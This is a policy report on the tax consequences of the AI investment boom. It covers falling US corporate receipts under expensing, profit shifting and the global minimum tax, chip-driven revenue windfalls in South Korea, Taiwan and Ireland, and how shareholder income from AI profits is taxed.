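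Corporate tax receipts were $210 billion in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, down 30 percent from $298 billion a year earlier, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) for May. CBO attributed the fall to the larger investment deductions, which offset the increase it would otherwise have expected from rising corporate income. By September, receipts were down $96 billion, or 25 percent, according to the Politico article *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026).

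Corporate tax payments in September 2025 were probably about $65 billion. If the September 2026 payments were the same or up to a quarter lower, full-year corporate receipts were $340 billion to $355 billion, or about 1.1 percent of GDP. That is $50 billion to $65 billion below CBO's February forecast. Since total receipts excluding customs duties still exceeded the forecast by roughly $50 billion, taxes paid mainly by individuals must have exceeded it by $100 billion or more. American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report* (2026) shows individual income tax receipts up $164 billion, or 7 percent, in the first ten months.

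The drop also slowed during the year. Receipts were $88 billion lower after eight months and $96 billion lower after eleven, so receipts from June through August were only about $8 billion, or 9 percent, lower than a year earlier.

### What the AI companies paid

Microsoft told investors in July that its current tax bill was $2.5 billion, down from $14.1 billion a year earlier, even as its income rose sharply. Companies will spend nearly $600 billion on AI in the United States this year, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Faler quotes. Deducting all of that at once would lower this year's tax by $126 billion, compared with $25 billion if companies spread the deduction evenly over five years. The difference of about $100 billion is close to the fall in receipts, but it overstates AI's contribution because buildings don't qualify for immediate deduction, some buyers have no profit to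 deduct from, and the year before also had large AI purchases and partial expensing. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the true figure until they file their annual returns.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported $53.5 billion of profit before tax for the first nine months of 2026 and $1.03 billion of tax, an effective rate of 2 percent. In *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%*, Gioino (2026) attributes most of the low rate to one ruling. In February the Treasury let companies subtract certain research costs from earlier years when calculating the minimum tax, and Meta recorded an $8.03 billion benefit. Without it, the rate would have been about 17 percent.

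That rate includes deferred tax, so it shows little about how much tax Meta paid in those months. The benefit partly reversed a $15.93 billion charge from the third quarter of 2025, when Meta's effective rate was 87 percent. Meta wrote down its saved-up deductions that quarter because it expected to owe the minimum tax for years to come, which made them less valuable.

Meta's research credits, by contrast, lower its tax permanently. Gioino reports that they cut Meta's federal tax by $700 million in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and nearly $4 billion in 2025. Seven Democratic senators wrote to Meta in October, after the *New York Times* reported that the company had described its AI data centers to the tax authorities as experimental "pilot models." Meta says the facilities require real experimentation. If the tax authorities accept that argument, other companies could claim the credit for part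 of their own data centers, which could greatly increase the cost to the budget.

ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts* examined the 2025 accounts of 706 profitable American corporations. Together the companies owed current federal tax of 10.4 percent on $1.88 trillion of US profit, the lowest rate ITEP has found in more than 40 years of such studies. That was $198 billion less than they would have owed at the statutory rate of 21 percent. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft each fell short of that rate by between $13 billion and $19 billion. Those four, together with Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase, account for 42 percent of the total shortfall, or about $83 billion, according to ITEP's *Bigger Corporations, Bigger Tax Breaks*. *Tesla and 113 other companies paid no current federal income tax* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers the 114 firms that owed nothing.

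ITEP goes too far in calling the whole $198 billion a subsidy, because that total includes deductions that companies have only taken early as well as credits they will never have to pay back.

### Causes other than expensing

Part of the 2026 fall came from the end of a one-time levy, not from the 2025 law. The 2017 tax law imposed the levy on profits that American companies had accumulated abroad and let them pay it over eight years. The installments were 8 percent of the bill in each of the first five years, then 15, 20 and finally 25 percent. A company that owed $10 billion would have paid $2 billion in 2024, $2.5 billion in 2025 and nothing in 2026. Faler notes that many companies made their last payment in 2025. The end of these payments exaggerates the drop in 2026, but the levy also raised receipts in 2025, so the rest of the corporate tax fell by more than 15 percent that year.

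Tariffs reduced corporate tax receipts in both years. An importer deducts the duty it pays as a cost, so higher tariffs reduce its taxable profit unless it raises its prices. Customs duties rose by $118 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates 2025 Deficit Totaled $1.8 Trillion*. If importers had absorbed the whole increase, they would have owed about $25 billion less corporate tax, about a third of that year's $77 billion fall in receipts. They passed some of the cost on to customers, so the true effect was smaller.

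The $145 billion of tariff refunds that followed the Supreme Court's ruling should raise corporate tax receipts, because a company that deducted a duty generally has to count the refund as income. This could eventually add as much as $30 billion. The government paid $22 billion of refunds in May, according to Bloomberg's *US refunds $22 billion tariffs, offsetting customs revenue* (2026). The refunds may be one reason corporate receipts fell much less over the summer.

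The government also loosened the minimum tax, which would otherwise have offset some of the savings from the new deductions. The Treasury's ruling on research costs helped Meta, and the 2025 law included a carve-out for oil and gas producers. One of them, Devon Energy, said it no longer expected to owe the minimum tax and that its current tax rate would be 5 to 10 percent.

Expensing and the research deductions are still the most likely main cause. York estimates their combined first-year cost at $148 billion, far above any plausible figure for tariffs, and CBO cited investment deductions when explaining the 2026 fall. Business investment was running $178 billion above CBO's projection in the second quarter of 2026. If corporations could expense all of that, their tax would fall by up to $37 billion a year, more than half of the shortfall against the February forecast.

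### Whether the revenue is only delayed

Supporters of the law say the lost revenue will come back. The S Corporation Association, a lobby group for closely held companies, points out that receipts also fell after earlier rounds of accelerated deductions and later recovered. It concedes that some of those recoveries came as Congress scaled the deductions back, but this time Congress has made the deductions permanent.

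York makes the argument more precise by dividing corporate tax receipts by the tax rate, which shows how much each percentage point raises in 2025 dollars. Before the law, CBO's projections implied $23 billion a point for 2026. The Tax Foundation expects $16 billion. At the 21 percent tax rate, that comes to about $336 billion, very close to what the government seems to have collected. The Tax Foundation expects revenue per point to be within $1 billion of CBO's earlier projection by 2035, so the remaining loss would be at most $21 billion a year. That forecast assumes the law makes the economy grow faster.

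The White House, which promoted the law, also projects a recovery in dollars, but not as a share of GDP. In its April figures, corporate receipts fall to $398.6 billion in 2026, pass their 2025 level in 2028 and their 2024 level in 2031, and reach $653.4 billion in 2036. The same figures imply that corporate tax will bring in about 1.2 percent of GDP in 2036, compared with 1.5 percent in 2025 and an average of 1.7 percent over the past half century.

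The server example explains part of the difference between these claims. A company pays the tax it deferred on a given server within a few years. But the shortfall in the Treasury's total receipts lasts as long as purchases keep growing, and AI purchases are growing very fast. A slowdown in AI investment would therefore raise corporate receipts for a few years, provided the companies were still profitable.

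### Whether the companies would have invested anyway

Critics say the government is paying companies to do what they had already decided to do. Matt Gardner of ITEP told Faler that the idea that tax law is behind the AI buildout "doesn't pass the laugh test." Microsoft announced in January 2025, six months before the law passed, that it planned to spend about $80 billion on data centers in a single year.

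The size of the incentive supports the critics, at least for servers. At a 7 percent discount rate, deducting the cost of a $100 server in five equal yearly amounts saves tax worth $18.43 today, while expensing it, or deducting it all at once, saves $21. The difference is like a discount of about 2.6 percent on the price, and the gain over the old rules is smaller. A discount that small is unlikely to explain why companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. While chips are scarce, some of the benefit may also go to chip makers through higher prices.

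The best evidence that expensing does increase investment is a study of more than 120,000 firms, which the S Corporation Association cites. It found that accelerated deductions raised investment in qualifying equipment, relative to equipment that did not qualify, by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010. This is good evidence about investment in general, but small firms responded 95 percent more than big ones, and a handful of very large companies do most of the spending on AI, so it is weak evidence that expensing increases AI investment.

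The study also found that firms respond strongly when a tax break gives them cash immediately. This response could be stronger among AI companies than their size suggests, because even the largest are running short of cash. Gioino reports that Meta's management expects to have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as autumn 2026. A company in that position may much prefer $21 now to the same amount spread over five years.

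The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If expensing only delays tax, it costs the government little in the long run, but it also gives a company with plenty of cash little reason to buy more servers. Credits are easier to criticize because the government never gets that money back.

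## Which country collects the tax on AI profits

The United States can tax only part of the world's profit from AI. South Korean and Taiwanese factories make many of the chips in American data centers, and people in most countries pay for American AI services. Each of those countries can tax some of the resulting profit. How much each country collects depends largely on which company in a corporate group owns the software and on the prices that companies in the group charge one another.

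### How tax law assigns profit to a country

A company pays tax in the country where it is resident. The United States treats a company as resident if it is incorporated there, while many other countries also consider where its directors run it. A company may owe tax in other countries too, but usually only if it has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office, a factory or an agent who signs contracts for it. A website with French customers is not normally a permanent establishment in France.

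Most multinationals set up a subsidiary in each large market, and each subsidiary is a taxpayer in its own country. Transfer prices, the prices a group's companies charge each other, determine how its profit is split between those countries. Tax authorities expect these prices to match what unrelated companies would have agreed. This is easy to check for a server, which many companies buy and sell, but much harder for the exclusive right to sell a leading AI model, because no unrelated company has ever bought such a right.

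Within a corporate group, the company that owns the software and patents usually keeps the profit left after the other companies have earned an ordinary margin. A group can't easily move a chip factory, but it can move the rights to an AI model by signing a contract, as long as the new owner pays a plausible price and has some staff to manage the asset. Arranging the accounts so that profit is reported in low-tax countries is called profit shifting. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, a proposal from an advocacy group, cites estimates that profit shifting costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year.

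### An AI subscription sold in France

Suppose a US group sells AI subscriptions to French businesses for €100 million a year, before VAT. Its French subsidiary spends €20 million on sales and support staff and pays €77 million to a sister company that owns the model, which leaves the subsidiary a profit of €3 million. A 3 percent margin is plausible for a company that only resells someone else's product.

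The sister company is in a country with a 5 percent corporate tax. It pays an outside cloud provider €30 million for computing and pays the US parent €11 million for research that costs the parent €10 million. The sister company makes a profit of €36 million and the parent makes €1 million. The group earns €40 million in total.

France taxes the French subsidiary's €3 million profit at 25 percent and receives €0.75 million. If the subsidiary had paid €67 million for the model instead of €77 million, France would have received €3.25 million, so French tax inspectors care a great deal about that price.

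The low-tax country receives 5 percent of €36 million, or €1.8 million. The United States receives €0.21 million on the parent's research profit. It also has its own minimum tax on the profits of American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since 2026 the rate has been 12.6 percent, with a credit for 90 percent of the foreign tax paid. The tax on the €39 million earned abroad is €4.9 million. After a credit of €2.3 million, the United States collects another €2.6 million. The Treasury is still writing the detailed rules, and Law360's *Treasury Floats Foreign Income Rules After Budget Bill* covers its proposals.

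### The 15 percent global minimum tax

In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed through the OECD that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent in every country where they operate. The agreement, known as Pillar Two, covers groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year. A group works out its effective rate separately for each country. If the rate is below 15 percent, it owes a top-up:

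top-up = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − allowance)

The allowance is between 5 and 10 percent of the group's payroll and of its buildings and equipment in that country. It favors countries where groups have real operations, including data centers, over those where they only hold patents. The sister company in the example has hardly any staff or equipment, so its top-up tax is about 10 percent of €36 million, or €3.6 million.

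The low-tax country has the first right to collect this money, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can collect it. If that country doesn't either, the other countries where the group operates can divide the top-up among themselves.

American groups are exempt from the two fallback rules for financial years from the start of 2026. The countries in the OECD negotiations agreed to this in January 2026, when they accepted the US argument that its own minimum taxes are enough. American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that levy them, so the Windfall Trust overstates the exemption when it describes the global minimum tax as going ahead without American multinationals.

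The table shows what each treasury receives from the French sales, in millions of euros. The last column covers the case where the US parent owns the model and pays the 14 percent US rate on profit from selling it abroad.

| Treasury | Model owned in low-tax country, no top-up | Model owned in low-tax country, domestic top-up | Model owned in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
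| Low-tax country | 1.80 | 5.40 | 0 |
| United States | 2.83 | 0.21 | 5.18 |
| Total | 5.38 | 6.36 | 5.93 |

The top-up raises the group's total tax by only about €1 million, because most of it replaces tax the group would otherwise have paid to the United States. The low-tax country gains €3.6 million and the United States loses €2.6 million. Low-tax countries therefore have a strong reason to levy the tax themselves. France gets the same amount in all three cases.

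The global minimum tax is so new that there is little evidence of how much it raises worldwide. *Analysis of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on one company's review of filings in 34 jurisdictions. Ireland has published the clearest revenue estimate so far. Its ordinary rate is 12.5 percent, so topping it up to 15 percent raises a large company's bill by a fifth. The finance minister expects the top-up to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

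### Where technology profits already reach the budget

Corporate tax receipts have risen sharply in South Korea, Taiwan and Ireland but fallen in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

| Country | Corporate tax in 2025 | Corporate tax in 2026 | Share paid by the largest payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 84.6 trillion won | 136.4 trillion won (September forecast) | About a fifth from two chipmakers (first half of 2026) |
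| Taiwan | More than NT$1 trillion | More than NT$1.2 trillion (budget) | Perhaps a fifth from TSMC (2024) |
| Ireland | €32.9 billion | Well above €35.3 billion | 59% from ten groups (2025) |
| United States (fiscal years) | $452 billion | About $340–355 billion | Roughly 43% from 706 companies (2025) |

**South Korea.** Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the world's advanced memory chips, which AI servers need in large quantities. The finance ministry expected their combined operating profit to rise from 91 trillion won in 2025 to 638 trillion won (about $470 billion) in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The ministry forecast a 61 percent rise in corporate tax revenue. It also expected bonuses at chip companies and a special Samsung dividend to help raise income tax revenue by 17 percent.

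Jun (2026) reports in *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* that Korea's corporate tax receipts for January to July were only 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier. Receipts for January to September were up 51.9 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026). Korean companies pay an installment in August and September and settle the rest the following spring, so much of the tax on 2026 profits will arrive in 2027. The ministry forecasts 216.7 trillion won in corporate tax for 2027, more than the 180 trillion won it expects from income tax, according to Park (2026), in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*.

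Samsung Electronics and SK hynix paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). That is about a fifth of the corporate tax the government had collected by July, though the companies' figures may include some foreign tax. Their share is likely to be much larger in 2027, when corporate tax revenue is forecast to be 132 trillion won higher than in 2025. That increase is about 60 percent of the 2027 total, and most of it comes from chips.

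Most of the windfall has gone toward borrowing less. In the first nine months of 2026, total government revenue was 124.6 trillion won higher than a year earlier, and spending was 40.7 trillion won higher, about a third as much. That was partly because the money was unexpected. The government raised its forecast of 2026 tax revenue in a supplementary budget in April, and by September it expected 63.2 trillion won more than that, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s tax windfall gives Seoul new room to spend* (2026). Park reports calls for new fiscal rules and a "Future Fund" to smooth out swings in revenue, and Jun puts the fund's potential resources at 212.3 trillion won. There is a good case for saving, because corporate tax revenue fell from about 104 trillion won in 2022 to about 63 trillion won in 2024, after an earlier chip boom ended.

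**Taiwan.** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors that Nvidia and most other AI chip companies design. It was Taiwan's most profitable company in 2025, when the 5,000 largest companies there earned a record total profit, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's top 5,000 firms post record profit in 2025; TSMC most profitable* (2026). The finance ministry credits AI for the growth in corporate tax, which has exceeded NT$1 trillion for four years in a row. The ministry collected NT$780.3 billion in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of the amount budgeted for the year, according to the Central News Agency's *財部：今年營所稅估逾1.2兆元 可望再創新高* (2026). Most of this is tax on 2025 profits, because Taiwanese companies settle their tax for the previous year in May.

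TSMC's 2024 accounts show an income tax charge of about NT$230 billion. That would be about a fifth of Taiwan's corporate tax revenue, but the charge includes foreign tax and tax that was not yet due.

The boom also raises revenue through the stock market. Taiwan taxes every sale of shares, and heavy trading helped push total tax revenue to a record in the first eight months of 2026 (Hsu, *Tax revenue surges amid boom in stock market*, 2026). Taiwan used part of its recent surpluses to pay each resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in late 2025. The finance minister has since promised fiscal discipline because an aging population will reduce revenue (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to observe fiscal discipline on expected revenue shortfall*, 2026).

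**Ireland.** Ireland's corporate tax receipts depend on where American companies hold their patents and software as well as on what they make in the country. The tax authority's annual report, Revenue Commissioners' *Corporation Tax* (2026), shows that foreign-owned multinationals paid 87 percent of corporate tax in 2025, excluding the back taxes Apple had to pay after a European court ruling in 2024. The ten largest groups paid 59 percent, up from 32 percent in 2008, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the state's independent budget watchdog.

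Three companies paid 46 percent of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024, or about €13 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland More Reliant on Tax from Multinationals, Watchdog Warns* (2026). The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) names them. Eli Lilly is a drug company and most of Apple's profit comes from phones, so only part of Ireland's windfall comes from AI. Ireland is still good evidence of what happens when a few technology companies book large profits in one country.

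The ten biggest corporate taxpayers in Ireland also employ about 39,000 people there at an average of €119,000 a year, and payroll taxes take about 45 percent of their pay, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council. Those payroll taxes come to about €2.1 billion a year, compared with €18.6 billion in corporate tax from the same companies.

Ireland's corporate tax receipts are still growing. In November, the biggest month for receipts, the government collected €10.8 billion in 2026, up from €10 billion in 2025. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) links the result to strong earnings in the technology sector. In September the finance department said receipts for the year would exceed its €35.3 billion forecast by "a wide margin", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026).

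Ireland has set up two savings funds for this money. The Future Ireland Fund is mainly for the cost of an aging population, and a smaller fund is for infrastructure, climate and nature. The government had put about €16 billion into them by late 2025, according to the finance minister's statement in the Government of Ireland's *Tax growth remains steady to end October*.

The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council thinks the government is spending too much of its corporate tax revenue. The council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (June 2026) estimates that the 2026 budget would show a deficit of €11 billion instead of a surplus of €9 billion without "excess" corporate tax, meaning receipts that Ireland's domestic economy doesn't explain. That underlying deficit would reach almost €21 billion by 2030. Under the June plans, the government would save only about €1 of every €6 of corporate tax. After the October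 budget, the council put the figure at €1 in €7, according to The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026).

Under the plans in the June report, the government would also put more into its savings funds than its surplus covers. Contributions, including those to the social insurance fund, rise from about €12 billion in 2026 to €18 billion in 2030, while the surplus shrinks from €9 billion to €6 billion. The gap totals more than €40 billion over the five years, and the government would have to borrow to cover much of it. Borrowing to save can make sense if the fund earns more than the interest on the debt, but it does not reduce the budget's dependence on three companies. The council wants the government to continue the contributions, fund them from larger surpluses, and write a spending rule into law.

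Higher receipts than forecast would narrow the gap, provided the government doesn't spend them. The council also warns that past changes in international tax rules helped Ireland, and that future changes could reduce its revenue.

American companies earn more from AI than companies anywhere else, yet US corporate tax receipts fell in 2025 and 2026, mainly because of the investment deductions described in the previous section. When an American cloud company buys memory chips from SK hynix, the purchase lowers the buyer's US tax that year, while Korea taxes SK hynix's profit on the sale.

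Profit shifting also reduces revenue. The RAND study *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) lists the transfer of intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries among the practices that Congress should stop. *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026), by the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax havens, finds that major American companies often pay more tax abroad than at home. That alone doesn't prove profit shifting, since large deductions at home would have the same effect. The federal government had no windfall to save and ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026.

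The largest payers' share in the table is rough because it compares the tax that ITEP's 706 companies reported for 2025 with the year's receipts. Even so, US corporate tax revenue clearly depends much less on a handful of companies than Ireland's does.

### Countries that only buy AI services

Most countries have no chipmaker like TSMC and no Apple subsidiary that holds many patents. If companies in these countries replace staff with AI services from abroad, the countries lose the tax on those wages, while most of the AI provider's profit is taxable elsewhere. Google already pays more than 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue, according to the Windfall Trust.

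Suppose a company replaces a clerk who costs it €50,000 a year with a foreign AI service that costs €30,000. Taxes on labor are 35 percent of labor cost, which is about the OECD average, VAT is 20 percent and corporate tax is 20 percent. The government loses €17,500 of income tax and social contributions. If the clerk finds no other work and had been spending all of her €32,500 take-home pay, the government also loses about €5,400 of VAT.

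The company's profit rises by €20,000, which brings in €4,000 of corporate tax. If the owners spend the remaining €16,000, VAT on that adds about €2,700. The AI provider's local sales company earns perhaps €900 and pays €180. Altogether the government gets back about €6,900 of the €22,900 it lost, or 30 percent, before counting unemployment benefits or any tax on dividends. If the company's owners live abroad, the government gets back less, because they spend the money elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model.

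The government also loses VAT in this example. People in the country have less to spend, because €30,000 that used to be a local wage now goes abroad, so the government collects less VAT on their purchases. The company claims back the VAT on the AI service, so the government keeps no VAT from that purchase. When households buy AI subscriptions, the government keeps the VAT even if the seller is foreign, but most of it replaces VAT on other things they would have bought.

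The outcome depends mostly on whether the clerk finds another job. The government breaks even if her new job pays about 70 percent of her old salary, and is €6,900 a year better off if it pays the same. VAT is useful to a country that buys AI from abroad because it taxes consumption at home, regardless of where companies report their profits, so revenue grows if AI makes the country richer. But VAT can't replace tax on income that has left the country.

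### Claims on foreign companies' profit and revenue

Buying countries have tried to get a larger share in two ways. The OECD's Pillar One would let them tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profit above a 10 percent margin, divided according to where the customers are. The group in the French example has a 40 percent margin, so if it were large enough to be covered, €7.5 million of its profit would become taxable in France. At a 25 percent tax rate, France would collect almost €1.9 million on that, compared with the €0.75 million it gets now. But Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections.

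Some governments have instead introduced digital services taxes, which apply to a foreign company's local revenue and so make transfer prices irrelevant. In 2019, France introduced a 3 percent tax on revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. It generally does not cover AI subscriptions, but it could cover advertisements in a chatbot. If it applied to the €100 million of sales in the example, it would raise €3 million, four times as much as the French profit tax.

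A tax on revenue is owed regardless of costs, which is a serious problem for AI. A developer that loses money on every subscription would owe the same €3 million as one with the same revenue and a 40 percent margin. Companies may also pass the tax on to local customers. The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against American companies and has threatened tariffs. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks.

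Negotiations continue at the OECD and the United Nations. Countries in the OECD's tax forum have asked the organization to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. At the United Nations, some governments want a new tax convention to require countries to renegotiate their treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. Those treaties contain the permanent establishment rule, which keeps most countries from taxing a foreign AI company that has customers but no office there.

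## Taxes on shareholders: dividends, capital gains and employee stock

Profit left after corporate tax belongs to a company's shareholders, and the United States can tax it again when it reaches them. This second tax is often small because many shareholders are exempt and the others can defer it for decades. Employees who receive shares as pay cannot defer their tax this way.

### How much tax $100 of profit bears

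Suppose a US company earns an extra $100 and pays the full 21 percent corporate tax, which leaves $79. If it pays the $79 as a dividend to an American in the top bracket, she owes 23.8 percent of it, or $18.80. (The rate is 20 percent plus a 3.8 percent tax on the investment income of high earners.) The two taxes come to $39.80. A pension fund or a charity owes nothing on the same dividend, so the total tax is $21.

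The company can also keep the $79. If its shares rise by that amount, the shareholder owes nothing until she sells them, and the delay lowers the tax's cost to her. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, assume an effective rate of 9 percent on such gains. At that rate the shareholder's tax is $7.11 and the combined tax is $28.11.

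A fair comparison with wages starts from $100 that the company spends on an employee, including its share of payroll tax. For a single worker earning $80,000, $92.89 of that is salary. Payroll taxes come to $14.21 and income tax, at 22 percent, to $20.44, for a total of $34.65. An executive in the 37 percent bracket earns far more than the Social Security ceiling, so Medicare tax is the only payroll tax on an additional $100 of company spending, and the total with income tax is $40.22.

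| Who receives the $100 | Corporate tax ($) | Other federal tax ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-bracket American, as a dividend | 21.00 | 18.80 | 39.80 |
| American shareholder, as a higher share price | 21.00 | 7.11 | 28.11 |
| Foreign shareholder, as a dividend taxed at 15 percent | 21.00 | 11.85 | 32.85 |
| Foreign shareholder, as a higher share price | 21.00 | 0 | 21.00 |
| Pension fund or charity | 21.00 | 0 | 21.00 |
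| Executive, as pay | 0 | 40.22 | 40.22 |
| Worker on $80,000, as pay | 0 | 34.65 | 34.65 |

Once corporate tax is counted, a rich American's dividends are taxed almost exactly as much as salary. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* lists the top rates as 37 percent for wages, 21 percent for corporate profit and 23.8 percent for capital gains, and the last two can both apply to the same dollar. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, are still right that capital is taxed more lightly than wages overall, because companies keep much of their profit and tax-exempt investors own much of the stock.

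The table also assumes that the company pays the full 21 percent. Large profitable companies owed current tax of 10.4 percent on their 2025 profit, according to ITEP. At that rate, the total tax would be $31.72 for the dividend and $10.40 for the pension fund's share, though companies will pay some of the remaining corporate tax in later years.

### Why capital gains bear so little tax

Delaying the tax on a gain until the investor sells can halve the effective rate. Suppose an investor buys $10,000 of shares that grow 7 percent a year and pay no dividends. If she owed 23.8 percent of each year's gain, she would have about $47,500 after 30 years. If she instead owes the tax only when she sells, the full gain keeps compounding, and after 30 years she sells for $76,100, pays $15,700 in tax and keeps $60,400. The delay cuts her effective rate from 23.8 percent of each year's return to just under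 12 percent.

If she dies without selling, the tax on her gain disappears. Her heirs are treated as having bought the shares for $76,100, their value at her death, so they owe tax only on any later rise. This rule is called stepped-up basis. "Basis" is the tax term for the price an owner is treated as having paid.

A founder can spend the value of his shares without selling them. If he needs $1 million, he can borrow it against the shares and owe no tax, because a loan is not income. To get the same amount by selling shares that cost him almost nothing, he would have to sell $1.31 million of them to cover the tax. He pays interest on the loan, but borrowing leaves him better off as long as his shares grow faster than the debt. If he holds the shares until he dies, his heirs can sell some of them without paying tax on the gain and repay the bank.

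The 9 percent rate is therefore a guess at a mixture of investors who sell early, investors who sell late and investors who never sell. If three-quarters of all gains were like the 30-year sale and the rest passed to heirs, the average would be about 9 percent. Estimates of how much tax gains actually bear differ widely:

- Americans accrued $116 trillion of capital gains between 1954 and 2021 and reported less than 20 percent of it on tax forms, according to Equitable Growth's *New research finds capital gains are highly concentrated and hardly taxed*. If nobody ever paid tax on the rest, the effective rate would be below 5 percent, but owners will sell some of those assets later.
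- California's billionaires paid 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 through 2025, according to an estimate by Boll, Saez and Zucman that Dynan and colleagues cite. If their wealth grew 7 percent a year, that was about 3 percent of the growth.
- The legal scholar Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues also cite, argues that taxes already reach about 60 percent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 percent, counting gains they have not realized.

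Liscow's figure and the other two can all be right. Most people in the richest 0.1 percent have large salaries or business profits as well as shares, while a billionaire's income is mostly the rising value of a company he hasn't sold. AI has created a lot of this second kind of wealth, so 9 percent may be too high for the people who have gained most from it.

### Buybacks

A company can also return profit to shareholders by buying back its own shares, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the company. US public companies spend more than $1 trillion a year on buybacks, far more than on dividends, according to *Who's Left to Tax?* (Rosenthal and Mucciolo, 2024), a study from the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center.

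Suppose the company in the example uses its $79 to buy shares from an American who paid $39.50 for them. She owes tax only on her $39.50 gain, and that tax is $9.40. The company owes a 1 percent tax on the buyback, or 79 cents. Including the $21 of corporate income tax, the total is $31.19, compared with $39.80 for a dividend. Shareholders who don't sell owe nothing for now.

Foreign shareholders gain more from buybacks. The United States generally doesn't tax foreigners on gains from selling American shares, but taxes their dividends at 30 percent or, under many treaties, 15 percent. The total tax is $21.79 if a foreign investor sells into the buyback, compared with $32.85 if the investor receives a dividend taxed at 15 percent. Rosenthal and Mucciolo estimate that buybacks had an average tax advantage over dividends of 7.2 percent before the buyback tax, and attribute about two-thirds of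 it to foreign shareholders.

A 1 percent tax is too small to cancel that advantage. *Corporate Tax Planning Under the Stock Repurchase Excise Tax* reports early evidence of a sharp fall in buybacks in 2023, the year the tax began. But companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, bought back a record $293 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2025. The 2025 tax law left the buyback tax unchanged.

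### Who owns American shares

In 1965, Americans held 79 percent of US corporate stock in ordinary taxable accounts. By 2022 that share had fallen to 27 percent, according to the most recent available estimate, by Rosenthal and Mucciolo. Foreigners held 42 percent, retirement accounts held 27 percent, and most of the rest belonged to charities, governments and insurers.

The foreign share includes American subsidiaries that foreign companies own outright, such as those of the German company Siemens. For publicly traded stock, which includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, taxable accounts held 28 percent in 2022, foreign owners 32 percent and retirement accounts 34 percent.

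The income tax that retirees pay on withdrawals from a traditional retirement account is a tax on their past wages. Suppose a worker in the 22 percent bracket puts $100 of her pay into such an account, which saves her $22 of tax. The investment doubles, and she withdraws $200 and pays $44 at the same rate. If the government had collected the $22 at the start and invested it in the same shares, it would also have $44. The $44 is therefore the tax on her original pay plus the growth on that tax, and the government collects nothing on her own return.

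These ownership shares allow an estimate of the total tax on an average $100 of profit at a listed company. If the company keeps the $79, only the 28 percent of holders with taxable accounts owe the second tax. At the 9 percent rate, it averages about $2 across all holders, for a total of about $23. If the company pays everything out as dividends, the second tax averages at most about $9 if foreigners pay the 15 percent treaty rate, for a total of up to about $30. The total for most listed companies is probably nearer $23, since buybacks exceed dividends and the AI companies are keeping a lot of profit to invest.

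Stock ownership may have changed since 2022. Technology founders and employees hold much of their stock in taxable accounts, and that stock has risen faster than the market. Companies that had not listed their shares, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have also become more important. Private firms now hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000, according to figures from Trammell and Patel that Dynan and colleagues quote. A higher taxable share would bring the Treasury more revenue only when the owners sell.

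### How Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner reach 15 percent

Dynan and colleagues projected the budget in a future where all the extra income from AI goes to capital, using a single tax rate of 15 percent for that income. The table lists the steps and separates the published figures from the assumptions.

| Step | Rate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New investment that earns only the normal return | 10% | CBO's rates of about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings; the weighting is an assumption |
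| Gains on shares | 9% | Assumption: a third of 25.9 percent, the average federal tax rate of the top fifth of households |
| Existing assets and economic rent | 28% | Calculated from the 9 percent and the 21 percent corporate rate |
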